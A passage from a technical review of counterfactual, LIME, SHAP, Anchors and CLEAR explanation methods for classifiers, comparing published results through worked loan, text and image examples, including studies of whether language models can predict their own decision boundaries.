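| Diabetes (8) | 72 | 1,239 | 1,753 | 27,463 | 2.46 | 2.04 | 2.09 | 3.20 |
| Breast Cancer (9) | 67 | 2,045 | 890 | 36,803 | 2.45 | 2.42 | 3.36 | 2.62 |
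| KC2 (21) | 57 | 3,730 | 1,104 | 79,763 | 4.05 | 2.57 | 11.87 | 9.59 |

ACE consistently uses far fewer queries, but BayCon's counterfactuals are closer to the original input on all four data sets. ACE's counterfactuals are more plausible, while BayCon's often score as outliers. The paper combines the criteria in an overall score, and ACE usually wins, but the number of queries has the largest weight, at 35%.

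The paper also describes some results too favorably. In a separate test, each method explained the same two inputs from each data set 100 times. For one diabetes input, the average distance was 34.09 for ACE and 5.51 for Growing Spheres, which the paper calls "slightly better". These distances are in raw units, so the features with the largest numbers dominate them, but a sixfold difference is not slight. The paper also says that only ACE found valid counterfactuals in all 800 runs on numerical data, but its results show that Growing Spheres did too.

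The weakness of Growing Spheres is much clearer with categorical features. On a data set of tic-tac-toe positions, whose nine features are all categorical, it used 890,111 queries per run on one input and succeeded in 11% of the runs. On the other input, it stopped without success after a million queries every time. ACE succeeded every time, with 61 to 67 queries.

ACE makes so few queries that it relies heavily on the assumption that the score changes smoothly. The bank's small scheme fills 1.25% of the space. If the 30 initial points were drawn uniformly at random, all of them would miss the scheme about 69% of the time, and a smooth model fitted to those points would show no sign of it. A later query might still land there, but ACE has nothing like the dense ball of samples that Growing Spheres starts with.

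### One person or everyone

A perturbation search starts from scratch for each applicant, although NICE and the prototype method can reuse their labelled training cases. By contrast, the bank builds a map of the input space once, and each explanation then needs only a few queries for the binary search.

The query counts in *ACE* allow a rough comparison. One round of Becker and colleagues' division, with ten samples per region, takes 10 × 2ᴰ queries for D features. The last two columns give the number of people whose explanations would use at least as many queries.

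| Features | Queries for one round of the map | People: ACE | People: Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 36 | 1 |
| 9 | 5,120 | 77 | 1 |
| 21 | 20,971,520 | about 368,000 | 263 |

The comparison favors the map, because a single round leaves regions half as wide as the whole space, and every further round takes more queries. Even so, with four features a bank would save queries after a handful of applicants. With 21 features, it would need hundreds of thousands of applicants before the map matched ACE on queries, and it would have to rebuild the map whenever it retrained the model. Becker and colleagues' timings against Wachter's method show the same pattern.

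An outsider's choice of method also depends on what the model returns and what data are available. With a few dozen paid queries, ACE is the obvious candidate. If queries are free but the model returns only labels and no data are available, Growing Spheres will work on numerical features. A bank explaining its own forest has training data and unlimited queries, so NICE gives it a counterfactual for every applicant, though often one that is more distant than necessary. A binary search between that counterfactual and the applicant's original data would take about ten more queries and usually shorten the distance, but it might produce a less typical case.

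## Text, images and other inputs with many features

A loan application has a handful of features, but a text or a photograph has thousands. Text classifiers often use one yes-or-no feature for each word in the vocabulary, and one collection of tweets about airlines has 5,183 such features. One round of Becker and colleagues' division would split it into 2⁵¹⁸³ boxes. Even if a computer could store them, they would not be useful. Halving a yes-or-no feature separates "present" from "absent", so after one round the map would just list every possible combination of words, one per box.

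Pixels take many values, so a box over pixels can hold many images, but those images need not be related in meaning. If a photographed bird moves slightly to the left, most pixels change while the species stays the same. Text poses another problem because many classifiers turn words into vectors of numbers. Gilo and Markovitch (2024) point out in *A General Search-Based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* that changing those numbers produces another vector, which nobody can read.

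Methods for text, images and other inputs with many features work on one input at a time, and most change units that people recognise, such as words or parts of a bird in an image.

### Removing words until the class changes

Any one text contains few of the thousands of features. The airline tweets contain about eight vocabulary words each. Records of behaviour, such as the films someone has watched or the Facebook pages they have liked, are also sparse. The most common value of any feature in such data is "absent", so giving a word that value means removing it. SEDC, the word-removal method of Martens and Provost, searches only among the features that are present.

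*A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) defines an explanation as a set of features present in the instance whose removal changes the predicted class, where removing only some of them would not change it. In the paper's example, a model predicts from a user's film history that he is male. The explanation is that the model would not have made this prediction if *Die Hard*, *Taxi Driver* and *Mission Impossible* had all been missing from his history.

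Suppose an airline's classifier gives a tweet 4 points for "rude", 3 for "late", 1 for "crew" and none for any other word, and labels it a complaint at 3 points or more. The tweet "rude crew and late flight" scores 8. The classifier ignores "and", so SEDC starts by removing each of the other four words alone. The score is 4 without "rude", 5 without "late", 7 without "crew" and 8 without "flight", so the tweet is still labelled a complaint each time. Removing "rude" lowered the score most, so SEDC leaves it out and tries removing each of the other three words as well. Removing "late" too leaves 1 point, and the label changes. The search takes seven queries, plus one for the original tweet.

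Trying every combination would guarantee the smallest set, but a Facebook user with 85 likes has almost 33 million sets of five likes. SEDC instead uses a best-first search, which always extends the set with the lowest score so far. It finds a smallest set whenever the model is linear, meaning it adds up a fixed weight for each feature, as the airline's classifier does.

SEDC can search poorly on other models. Suppose the airline's classifier instead returns 1 if a tweet contains any word from a list that includes "rude" and "late", and 0 otherwise. If a tweet contains both words, removing any single word still returns 1, so SEDC has to pick one at random. In a four-word tweet, it soon finds the right combination anyway. With 85 likes, it may reach its limit on the number of sets to extend first. The same problem arises with any model that returns only labels.

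### Removing words in ranked order

Ramon and colleagues tried to avoid these stalls by ranking the words before removing any. They ranked them with LIME and SHAP, which remove random features from copies of the input and use the model's outputs on those copies to estimate a weight for each feature's contribution to the original output. The resulting methods, LIME-C and SHAP-C, remove the feature with the highest weight, then the top two, then the top three, until the class changes.

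With the list-based classifier, only the copies that lack both "rude" and "late" return 0. Both words therefore get high weights, while "crew" and "flight" get weights near zero. Removing the two top-ranked words changes the label. However, the ranking uses 5,000 queries and does not guarantee that every removed word was necessary.

Ramon and colleagues compared SEDC, LIME-C and SHAP-C on ten behavioural and three text data sets. They trained a linear and a nonlinear model on each and explained up to 300 positive predictions per model. A method failed if it had to remove 30 or more features or took five minutes. SEDC could extend at most 50 sets of features. On linear models, all three methods explained at least 97% of predictions on average. The table shows seven of the nonlinear models, with results in the order SEDC / LIME-C / SHAP-C. Explanation sizes include only the predictions that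 all three methods explained.

| Data set | Features present per case | Explained (%) | Median size | Median time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr comments | 3 | 29 / 29 / 29 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.00 / 0.24 / 0.01 |
| Airline tweets | 8 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.02 / 1.18 / 0.10 |
| Fraud | 14 | 100 / 100 / 75 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.02 / 0.65 / 0.05 |
| Newsgroup posts | 63 | 100 / 99 / 100 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.10 / 1.94 / 2.39 |
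| Facebook likes | 85 | 70 / 94 / 90 | 4.5 / 4 / 4.4 | 0.17 / 0.39 / 0.95 |
| Films watched (Movielens 1m) | 153 | 90 / 96 / 96 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 0.35 / 0.72 / 2.49 |
| Dating profiles (LibimSeTi) | 227 | 77 / 91 / 90 | 2.5 / 3 / 3 | 0.84 / 0.71 / 1.18 |

SEDC is the best choice for short texts, where it succeeds as often as the other methods in a fraction of the time. It compares less well with them when many features are present. Ramon and colleagues attribute most of its failures to the stall described above, so a higher limit would help but would take more time. They call SEDC the fastest method on every data set, but LIME-C has a lower median time on the dating profiles.

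SHAP-C's failures on the fraud data occurred because all its weights came out as zero for a quarter of the cases. Increasing the sample from 5,000 to 7,000 copies raised its success rate to as much as 100%.

The search probably did not cause the Flickr result. With about three features per case, there are only seven possible removals, and all three methods explained 29% of cases. For the other 71%, it seems that no removal changes the class, and a method that only removes features cannot find a counterfactual that requires adding one.

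### Replacing words

Removing "rude" and "late" also leaves a text that nobody would write. Gilo and Markovitch object that researchers usually use "counterfactual" to mean a complete text of another class, not a set of words to delete. Their method, TCE-SEARCH, replaces and inserts words as well as removing them. For example, it changes the "best" Punjabi food in a restaurant review to the "worst".

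The suggestions come mainly from a masked language model and a bank of words that occur unusually often in the wanted class. The masked language model is a network trained to fill gaps in sentences, which Gilo and Markovitch train further on texts of that class. To filter out implausible candidates, they discard any text whose prediction error under a second language model is more than 1.5 times that of the original text.

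TCE-SEARCH next extends the candidate with the lowest value of

(1 − w) · g + w · h, with h = max(0, (τ − p) / τ).

Here g is the candidate's distance from the original, p is its probability of the wanted class, and τ is the probability required, usually 0.5. Suppose candidate A has distance 0.1 and probability 0.3, and B has distance 0.3 and probability 0.45. Then h is 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. At w = 1 only the class matters, so the search extends B. At w = 0.25, A scores 0.175 and B scores 0.25, so the search extends A, which has the lower score. TCE-SEARCH starts at w = 1 to find a counterfactual quickly, then halves w and searches again for a closer one. It keeps the nearest training text of the wanted class as a fallback, so it always has a valid answer.

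On single sentences, TCE-SEARCH stayed much closer to the original than Polyjuice and Tailor, which generate whole rewritten sentences. For film reviews, its word edits amounted to 8.5% of the original's length, against 56% for Polyjuice and 66% for Tailor. On texts of up to 256 words, MiCE, which needs the classifier's gradients, made fewer word edits than TCE-SEARCH on Yelp reviews (27% against 56%) and Amazon reviews (32% against 45%). However, TCE-SEARCH stayed closer to the original in meaning and sentence structure on all four data sets.

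TCE-SEARCH also had more computing time. It could call its language models up to 2,000 times per text, compared with about 1,080 calls for MiCE and one per candidate sentence for the other two. These counts exclude queries to the classifier, so they do not show what the method would cost an outsider who pays per query.

Three raters scored 50 original film reviews and 50 counterfactuals from 1 to 5 on whether each text was a film review. The originals averaged 3.66 and the counterfactuals 3.33. Gilo and Markovitch found no statistically significant difference, but a test with only 50 pairs could easily miss one. The scores also measure whether the texts fit the genre rather than whether they read naturally.

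### Encode, move, decode

A different way to keep counterfactuals realistic is to search a learned representation, in which a short list of numbers stands for the whole input. An encoder E compresses the factual x into a code z = E(x), the search moves the code to z′, and a decoder D expands it into a full input x′ = D(z′). The objective resembles Wachter and colleagues', except that the search varies the code:

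minimise over z′: λ · loss(f(D(z′)), y′) + d(x, D(z′)).

If the decoder has learned to produce realistic faces or loan records, most codes near the input's code z will also give realistic results. REVISE searches these codes by following the classifier's gradient back through the decoder. Someone who can only query the classifier could instead sample codes in widening shells around z, as Growing Spheres does around the input x.

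In the loan example, suppose income and debt add up to 8 for almost all the bank's customers. The income alone can then serve as the code z, and the decoder turns z into the point (z, 8 − z). The applicant at (3, 5) has the code 3. Changing the code to 5 gives (5, 3), which the bank approves. The search covers one dimension instead of two, and the result looks like a real customer.

But now suppose the bank looks only at income and approves anyone with an income of at least 5. The method still returns (5, 3), although (5, 5) would also be approved. The cut in debt comes from the decoder, which has learned that people with higher incomes have lower debts. An applicant would wrongly conclude that debt mattered to the bank. The decoder can also alter an input before the search begins. For example, an applicant at (3, 4) does not fit the learned pattern, and the nearest point the decoder can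 produce is (3.5, 4.5).

A partial remedy is to restore the changed features to their original values one at a time and query the model again each time, as Growing Spheres does in its second phase. Restoring the debt gives (5, 5), which this bank approves, so the explanation no longer wrongly implies that the debt had to change. The restored point is closer to the original but less typical of the bank's customers, a common conflict between proximity and plausibility.

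*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) proposes a different standard of plausibility, under which a counterfactual should be consistent with what the model has learned about the data, even where that differs from the data. The paper measures this with the classifier's raw score for the wanted class, so the standard does not depend on a separate decoder. If a classifier has learned something absurd, a faithful counterfactual should look absurd too. An auditor can use such a counterfactual to examine the model, but it is useless as advice.

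*Tabular diffusion counterfactual explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2026) uses a diffusion model that works without a compressed code. The model learns to remove noise from records step by step. The method, TDCE, adds noise to the factual and then removes it, using the classifier's gradient to push each step towards the wanted class. For numerical features, a second term pulls the result back towards the factual.

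Categories have no gradient, so TDCE represents each categorical feature as a set of proportions and picks one category only at the end. Suppose the diffusion model gives 80% to a three-year loan and 20% to a five-year loan, and the classifier's guidance value is 0 for the first and 1.5 for the second. TDCE multiplies the proportions by e⁰ and e¹·⁵ and rescales them to 47% and 53%. Zhang, Barr and Paisley call TDCE model-agnostic because it works on any differentiable classifier, but it needs gradients, so query access alone is not enough.

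The method was compared with three methods that encode an input, move the encoding and decode the result (REVISE, CCHVAE and CLUE), and with several others. Each cell in the table below gives the share of valid counterfactuals, then the average squared distance over the numerical features.

| Method | Lending Club | Give Me Some Credit | Adult | Law school | Seconds per 100 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
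| Wachter | 60% / 0.34 | 73% / 0.03 | 57% / 0.27 | 58% / 0.17 | 0.9–1.1 |
| REVISE | 99% / 0.59 | 80% / 0.23 | 58% / 0.99 | 61% / 0.71 | 0.8–1.2 |
| CCHVAE | 99% / 0.56 | 77% / 0.21 | 61% / 0.79 | 99% / 0.99 | 0.8–1.3 |
| CLUE | 83% / 0.70 | 81% / 0.18 | 62% / 0.81 | 99% / 0.79 | 0.9–1.3 |
| CounterNet | 99% / 0.35 | 97% / 0.20 | 94% / 0.86 | 99% / 0.79 | 0.1–0.2 |
| TDCE | 99% / 0.59 | 99% / 0.18 | 94% / 0.85 | 99% / 0.81 | 0.3–0.5 |

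TDCE is the most reliable method here that can explain an existing classifier. CounterNet is faster and nearly as valid, but it trains the classifier and the explainer together, so it cannot explain a model that a bank already uses. The short distances for Wachter's method mean little, because the average includes the many points that never changed class. Its low validity may be partly due to the settings, since the method can keep raising λ, the weight on reaching the wanted score, until the class changes.

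On the Lending Club data, the classifier's decision depends mostly on the applicant's credit score and much less on the length of the loan. Zhang, Barr and Paisley report that the other methods tended to leave the loan length alone, while TDCE changed it more, so that its counterfactuals matched the mix of loan lengths in the wanted class. They present this as an advantage, and it does make the counterfactuals more typical, but it makes them worse explanations of the classifier, because a reader will take every listed change as a reason for the decision.

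### Swapping parts of an image

*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) presents FG-VCE, a method that explains why an image classifier mislabelled a photograph, for example why it labelled a cactus wren as a roadrunner. FG-VCE takes realistic material from other photographs instead of generating it. It uses the grid of features from the classifier's last convolutional layer, where each cell describes roughly one patch of the photograph.

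FG-VCE first scores each cell by weakening it and recording how far the prediction falls:

score of a cell = p(full grid) − p(grid with that cell weakened).

Suppose the network's probability for "roadrunner" falls from 0.70 to 0.45 when FG-VCE weakens a cell on the bird's head. The cell's score is the drop, 0.25. Because neighbouring cells share information, the method also weakens the closest ones by 46% and those two cells away by 4%. Zhang, Yin and Lee call the score an approximate Shapley value, the quantity SHAP estimates, but a Shapley value averages over many combinations of parts and this score uses only one.

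The method then takes the highest-scoring cell and looks for a replacement among the most important cells of 20 correctly classified photographs. It picks the one that best combines similarity to the old cell with a high probability of the right class. It replaces the old cell and runs the rest of the network, repeating the process until the prediction is correct or it reaches 100 rounds. Comparing the grid before and after shows which areas supported each class. For the wren, the head supported "roadrunner" and the area around the foot supported "cactus wren".

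The paper calls its scoring step "saliency partition". This step divides a single photograph into cells with importance scores, whereas Becker and colleagues' method divides the space of all possible inputs into regions with class labels. Each new photograph needs new scores, so the step does not produce a reusable map. FG-VCE also needs access to the network's internal layers. The final grid may not correspond to any possible photograph, so nobody can check the counterfactual by sending it to the model as an ordinary query.

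Zhang, Yin and Lee tested the highlighted areas on photographs of birds and dogs. In the deletion test, they blurred the areas in order of importance and measured how well the network still recognised the class, so lower is better. In the insertion test, they restored the areas to a blurred image, so higher is better. On the bird photographs with a ResNet-50 network, FG-VCE scored 43.0 on insertion, against 41.3 for the next best method, and 10.3 on deletion, against 11.1. (Another table in the paper gives 9.3 for the same deletion test.) With a VGG-16 network, FG-CAM did clearly better on insertion, scoring 39.3 against 34.3 for FG-VCE. FG-VCE took 5.2 seconds per explanation, compared with 6.7 for an earlier method that also swaps parts. The two tests measure whether the highlighted areas matter to the network, but not how few swaps would have been enough.

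### Asking a language model about its own decision

When the classifier is a large language model, a user can ask it what change to the input would have led to a different answer. The user can then test the reply with one more query, by submitting the changed input in a new conversation.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this test on seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. The researchers queried each model on every input, so they knew its decision boundary and the nearest counterfactual for each case. They measured excess distance, which is how much farther the model's proposed counterfactual was from the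 original input than the nearest counterfactual was, as a fraction of the largest possible distance.

When the request did not mention closeness, the proposals were nearly always valid but far away. All of o3's proposals were valid, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked how a cheaper house could pass $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time, one with 10,000 square feet and the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of proposals were nearest counterfactuals.

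When the models were asked for the smallest possible change, their valid proposals became very close, with an excess distance of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3, but most proposals were invalid. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. The share of nearest counterfactuals rose to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out two possible causes. The first was an unstable boundary, which could make the task impossible. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its invalid proposals stayed invalid under every wording. The second, tested in the reasoning models, was trouble comparing distances. These models picked the nearest of four points at least 98% of the time. A likelier cause appeared in 30 written reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model. It compared distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answer, and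 it often referred to the classifier as if it were some other model. Telling it explicitly to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on ordinary text. Ten Llama and Qwen models classified film reviews and judged whether one statement followed from another, then edited each text to reverse their own answer. The table shows how often the edit succeeded, averaged over three ways of asking.

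| Task | Models | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama (1B to 70B) | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen (1.5B to 72B) | 12% | 87% |
| Statements | Llama (1B to 70B) | 20% | 89% |
| Statements | Qwen (1.5B to 72B) | 51% | 94% |

The sizes are in billions of parameters. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points on average. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and the Qwen results change little beyond 32 billion. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

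In one version of the prompt, the model first listed the words behind its decision and then changed only those. This usually kept the edit smaller and more often confined it to passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. Its effect on success was mixed. The success rate was higher than with the plain request in 11 of 20 comparisons, although Kalyvas and colleagues write that the method made the edits less successful. The rate fell for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, including by 11 percentage points for the 72B model on film reviews. For those models, the edits that looked more sensible to people reflected the model's behaviour less accurately.

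The high success rates are compatible with Mayne and colleagues' findings, because nobody can list every possible film review to find the nearest counterfactual. Kalyvas and colleagues measured only how much of the original text was kept. In their sample exchange, a model changes a review's description of a film from dull, predictable and unengaging to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". That reverses the label, but replacing "dull" alone might have been enough. Restoring one phrase at a time and querying the model again would test this.

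## LIME, SHAP and Anchors

A bank can explain a rejection without naming any change that would reverse it. It can use a feature attribution method, such as LIME or SHAP, to show how much each feature contributed to the decision, or use Anchors to give a condition that was enough for the rejection. All three methods are local and only need to query the classifier. The feature contributions from LIME and SHAP normally serve as the explanation, but Ramon and colleagues' LIME-C and SHAP-C used them only to decide which words to remove first.

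### A straight line through nearby answers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the assumption that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply close to one input. LIME makes many altered copies z of the factual x and queries the model on each. It then fits a linear model g to the answers by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

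Here f(z) is the model's score for a class (1 or 0 if the model returns only labels), D is a distance, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as one right beside the factual, and a copy at 2σ counts 2% as much. To keep the explanation short, LIME allows only a chosen number of features to have nonzero weights. It makes copies of a text by leaving out words, and copies of an image by greying out patches.

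For the applicant at (3, 5), count an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0. Suppose that LIME samples evenly from a square around the applicant and treats all the samples in it equally. The weights then depend on the size of the square:

| Sampling area | Share the bank approves | Weight of income | Weight of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature within 1.5 of the applicant's value | 0% | 0 | 0 |
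| Each feature within 3 | 2.8% | 0.023 | −0.023 |
| The whole input space | 14.1% | 0.066 | −0.066 |

The bank rejects every sample in the smallest square. A flat line fits those answers perfectly, so checking the fit would reveal no problem, but the explanation implies that neither income nor debt matters. In the two larger squares, the weights have the right signs, but they nearly triple from one square to the other even though the bank's rule stays the same.

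Neither line is a good guide to approval. The line fitted to the whole space reaches 0.5 only where income exceeds debt by about 5.5. The nearest point where it does so is about (6.7, 1.3), at a distance of 5.3, but the bank approves (5, 3), at a distance of only 2.83.

LIME's output also varies by chance. With only 100 samples from the middle square, LIME would miss every approval about 6% of the time and return zeros. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples or more, which reduces this risk but not the dependence on the sampling width.

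In *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021) tried to handle the case where nearly all samples fall in one class. Their version of LIME checks whether more than 10% of the samples received a positive decision. If not, it doubles the number of samples and alters more features in each. This may help when a decision depends on several features at once. But when no training data are available, their method alters a number by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1% of its value. For an income of 3, that is 0.03, so the threshold at 5 is about 67 standard deviations away and no realistic number of samples would reach it.

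LIME is better at showing which features a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on decision trees and logistic regressions trained to use at most ten features for any product review, so they knew which features it should find. LIME found more than 90% of them on average. A greedy removal search similar to SEDC did much worse on the trees, because changing one feature at a time often had no effect. LIME also showed that a classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". A developer can tell from those words, without a counterfactual, that the classifier has learned something useless.

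### Sharing out the difference from a reference

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, explains how the model's output for the factual differs from its output for a reference. The reference can be one input or the average over many. SHAP divides the difference among the features with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing the proceeds of cooperation between players:

φⱼ = Σ over sets S without j of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

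Here d is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the factual's values and the rest have the reference's values. The difference in the second bracket is the effect of adding feature j to S. The first bracket weights these effects so that φⱼ is their average over all the orders in which the features could be added.

The bank approves a reference applicant at (6, 2). If income changes first, to 3, the bank rejects (3, 2), so income accounts for the whole fall from 1 to 0. Changing debt to 5 afterwards makes no difference. If debt changes first, the bank rejects (6, 5), so debt accounts for the whole fall. The average over the two orders is −0.5 for each feature, and these averages add up to the total difference of −1.

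These values don't show the thresholds. The calculation uses only the four points (6, 2), (3, 2), (6, 5) and (3, 5), and a bank that required an income of 3.1 or 5.9 instead of 5 would make the same decision at each point. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020) make this point more generally in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*. SHAP first reduces each feature to "has the factual's value" or "unknown", so its values can't be used to predict the effect of a change of a particular size.

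SHAP values also depend on the choice of reference. Income and debt each receive −0.07 when the reference is the average of applicants spread evenly over the input space, because the bank approves only 14% of those applicants. Both receive 0 when the reference is a rejected applicant at (2, 6). All three results are correct explanations of the same rejection.

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every set of features. With 14 features, that means 16,384 sets, as many as the regions in one round of Becker and colleagues' division, and each set needs one query per reference applicant. Kernel SHAP, a common approximation, samples the sets and estimates the values with a weighted regression. As Geada and colleagues set out, a set of s features gets the weight

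(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. With 14 features, a set of one has a weight of 0.07 and a set of seven has a weight of 0.00008, so the very small and very large sets dominate the fit. Kernel SHAP therefore works much like LIME. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that these two methods and six others all approximate the model with a simpler function, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error.

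### Conditions that are enough

The LIME researchers published Anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule that holds for the factual and nearly guarantees the model's decision, whatever the values of the other features. In a census example from White and d'Avila Garcez, the model predicts an income of at most $50,000 for people who have never married and are 28 or younger. The model makes this prediction for 97% of the people who satisfy the rule (its precision), and 15% of all people satisfy it (its coverage). Anchors tests candidate rules by sampling and uses a bandit algorithm to decide which candidates to sample next.

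If applicants are spread evenly over the input space, these are some possible rules for the rejection at (3, 5):

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 85.9% | 100% |
| Income at most 5.7 | 95.4% | 71% |
| Income below 5 | 100% | 62.5% |
| Debt above 3 | 100% | 62.5% |
| Income below 5 and debt above 3 | 100% | 39% |

A user who accepts a precision of 95% might receive the rule "income at most 5.7", which covers more people than "income below 5" but puts the threshold in the wrong place. Precision also depends on the proportions of the classes. The rule in the first row has no conditions, but it is right 86% of the time because this bank rejects most people.

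"Income below 5" is a sufficient condition for rejection, but the applicant can't conclude that a higher income would bring approval, because the bank also rejects (6, 5), where "debt above 3" is sufficient on its own. A change reverses the decision only if it breaks every perfect anchor, meaning every rule with a precision of 100% that holds for the applicant. Here, the points that break both single-condition rules have an income of at least 5 and a debt of at most 3, and they make up exactly the approved rectangle. Every counterfactual can therefore be worked out from a complete list of perfect anchors, but one anchor isn't enough to identify any of them.

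An anchor can still give an applicant information that a counterfactual cannot. Someone whose income is stuck at 4 learns from the anchor "income below 5" that no reduction in debt will help. The counterfactual (5, 3) doesn't show this, because it is also consistent with the bank's alternative rule, which approves an income of 4 with no debt.

An anchor with precision below 100% can hide the easiest change. The bank's small scheme, for example, would fill only 2% of the region where income is below 5, so the rule "income below 5" would have a precision of 98% and pass a 95% requirement. An applicant who relied on it would give up on reducing the debt, although a reduction of 0.2 would be enough.

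### Do weights explain decisions?

In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue that feature weights are poorly suited to explaining decisions. They prefer counterfactual explanations like SEDC's, but give the features reference values instead of removing them. In the loan example, with a reference at (6, 2), the only such explanation consists of both income and debt.

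Their first objection is that LIME and SHAP usually explain a model's score, and a feature can have a large effect on the score without affecting the decision. In one of their examples, three yes-or-no features are all "yes", and the system acts if the score

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

is at least 1. The score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, so A₃ looks most important. But A₃ adds to the score only when A₁ or A₂ is already "yes", and by then the score has reached 1 without it. Changing A₃ can never change the decision.

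Calculating SHAP values for the decision instead of the score solves this problem and gives A₃ a value of 0. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then object, more seriously, that the weights still don't show how the features combine. Suppose a more lenient bank approves anyone who has either an income of at least 5 or a debt of at most 3. When the features change one at a time from the reference (6, 2) to the applicant's values (3, 5), the first change now makes no difference and the second causes the rejection. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so both again receive −0.5. The applicant would get the same explanation from both banks, although the lenient bank would approve them if either feature changed and the original bank would require both to change.

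The same thing happened with real loan data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, and simulated a system that refused credit when the predicted probability of default exceeded 23%. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and annual income to vary. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and setting either to its average would have reversed the refusal. When they lowered the cut-off by 2.5 percentage points, both had to change to reverse the refusal, but each weight stayed at 0.5.

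A weight of zero can also mislead. In another of their examples, the system acts if only A₁ is "yes", if only A₂ is "yes", or if all three features are "yes". When all three are "yes", changing any one of them reverses the decision. But A₃'s Shapley value is 0, because its positive contributions in some joining orders cancel its negative contributions in others.

Apart from the loan data, these cases are constructed, but the reason behind them is general. There are only d weights, but d features can combine to produce a decision in far more ways, so many different rules must share the same weights.

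The best reply is that counterfactuals are also incomplete. White and d'Avila Garcez make this case, though not in answer to Fernández-Loría and colleagues. They follow the philosopher James Woodward, who held that a satisfactory explanation includes a generalisation about how the outcome depends on its causes. Suppose a model gives someone a 75% probability of defaulting, and the bank tells them that a salary of $35,000 instead of $32,000 would have been enough. That counterfactual doesn't show what each feature contributed to the 75%, or whether, for example, years of employment matter only for people with salaries below $34,000.

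Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that feature-importance weights were never designed to explain decisions, and they list SHAP's theoretical basis and its use with any model among its advantages. If a bank sets interest rates by predicted risk, the score itself matters, so it is sensible to ask how the score divides among the features. Weights are also more compact than a full set of counterfactual explanations. In the Lending Club study, which used 12 features, one refused applicant had 15 counterfactual explanations and another had six. Their most important features according to SHAP were the same, but they had only one counterfactual explanation in common.

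Their counterfactuals depend on the reference, as SHAP values do. With average values as the reference, one explanation for a refusal was that the loan was $16,122 larger than average. When the researchers used values predicted from similar approved applicants, the loan was only $123 larger than expected, and the only explanation was an income $32,568 below the predicted value. Searching for the nearest counterfactual avoids the need to choose a reference, but it requires a choice of distance measure.

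Geada and colleagues suggest using LIME to find what affected the decision, SHAP to find by how much, and counterfactuals to find what someone could do differently next time. This is a fair summary of what people want from the three methods, but SHAP's measure of "how much" is useful only to people who care about the comparison with the reference.

### Correcting a regression at the boundary

White and d'Avila Garcez combine the two kinds of explanation in a method called CLEAR. It fits a regression near the factual, as LIME does, but checks the regression against points on the decision boundary:

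1. For each feature, CLEAR changes the value step by step, leaving the others alone, until the model's class changes. The size of that change is the true distance to the boundary along that feature.
2. It creates 50,000 random points, queries the model on all of them, and keeps about 200. It picks these near the factual but balances them between the classes, so that they reach just past the boundary.
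3. It fits a regression that must give the model's own score at the factual. The regression can include squares and products of features, which LIME's line cannot.
4. It uses the regression to estimate how far each feature would have to move to reach the boundary. The difference between the estimate and the true distance is the fidelity error.
5. It can then add the boundary points to the 200, with ten times the weight of the others, and fit the regression again.

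In an example from a data set on diabetes, a neural network gives a patient a probability of 0.69 of having the disease. With the patient's blood pressure filled in, CLEAR's regression for the logarithm of the odds is

−0.04 + 1.73 · glucose − 0.31 · glucose².

(An earlier line of the paper prints the last term with a plus sign, but only the minus gives 0.69.) At a probability of 0.5, the log odds are 0, and solving the equation gives a glucose value of about 0.025 on the scale used. The patient's value is 0.537, so the estimated change is −0.512. The search in the first step found a true change of −0.557, so the fidelity error is 0.045. The patient's doctor gets the counterfactual, along with an equation that shows how glucose affects the prediction nearby and a measure of how far to trust that equation.

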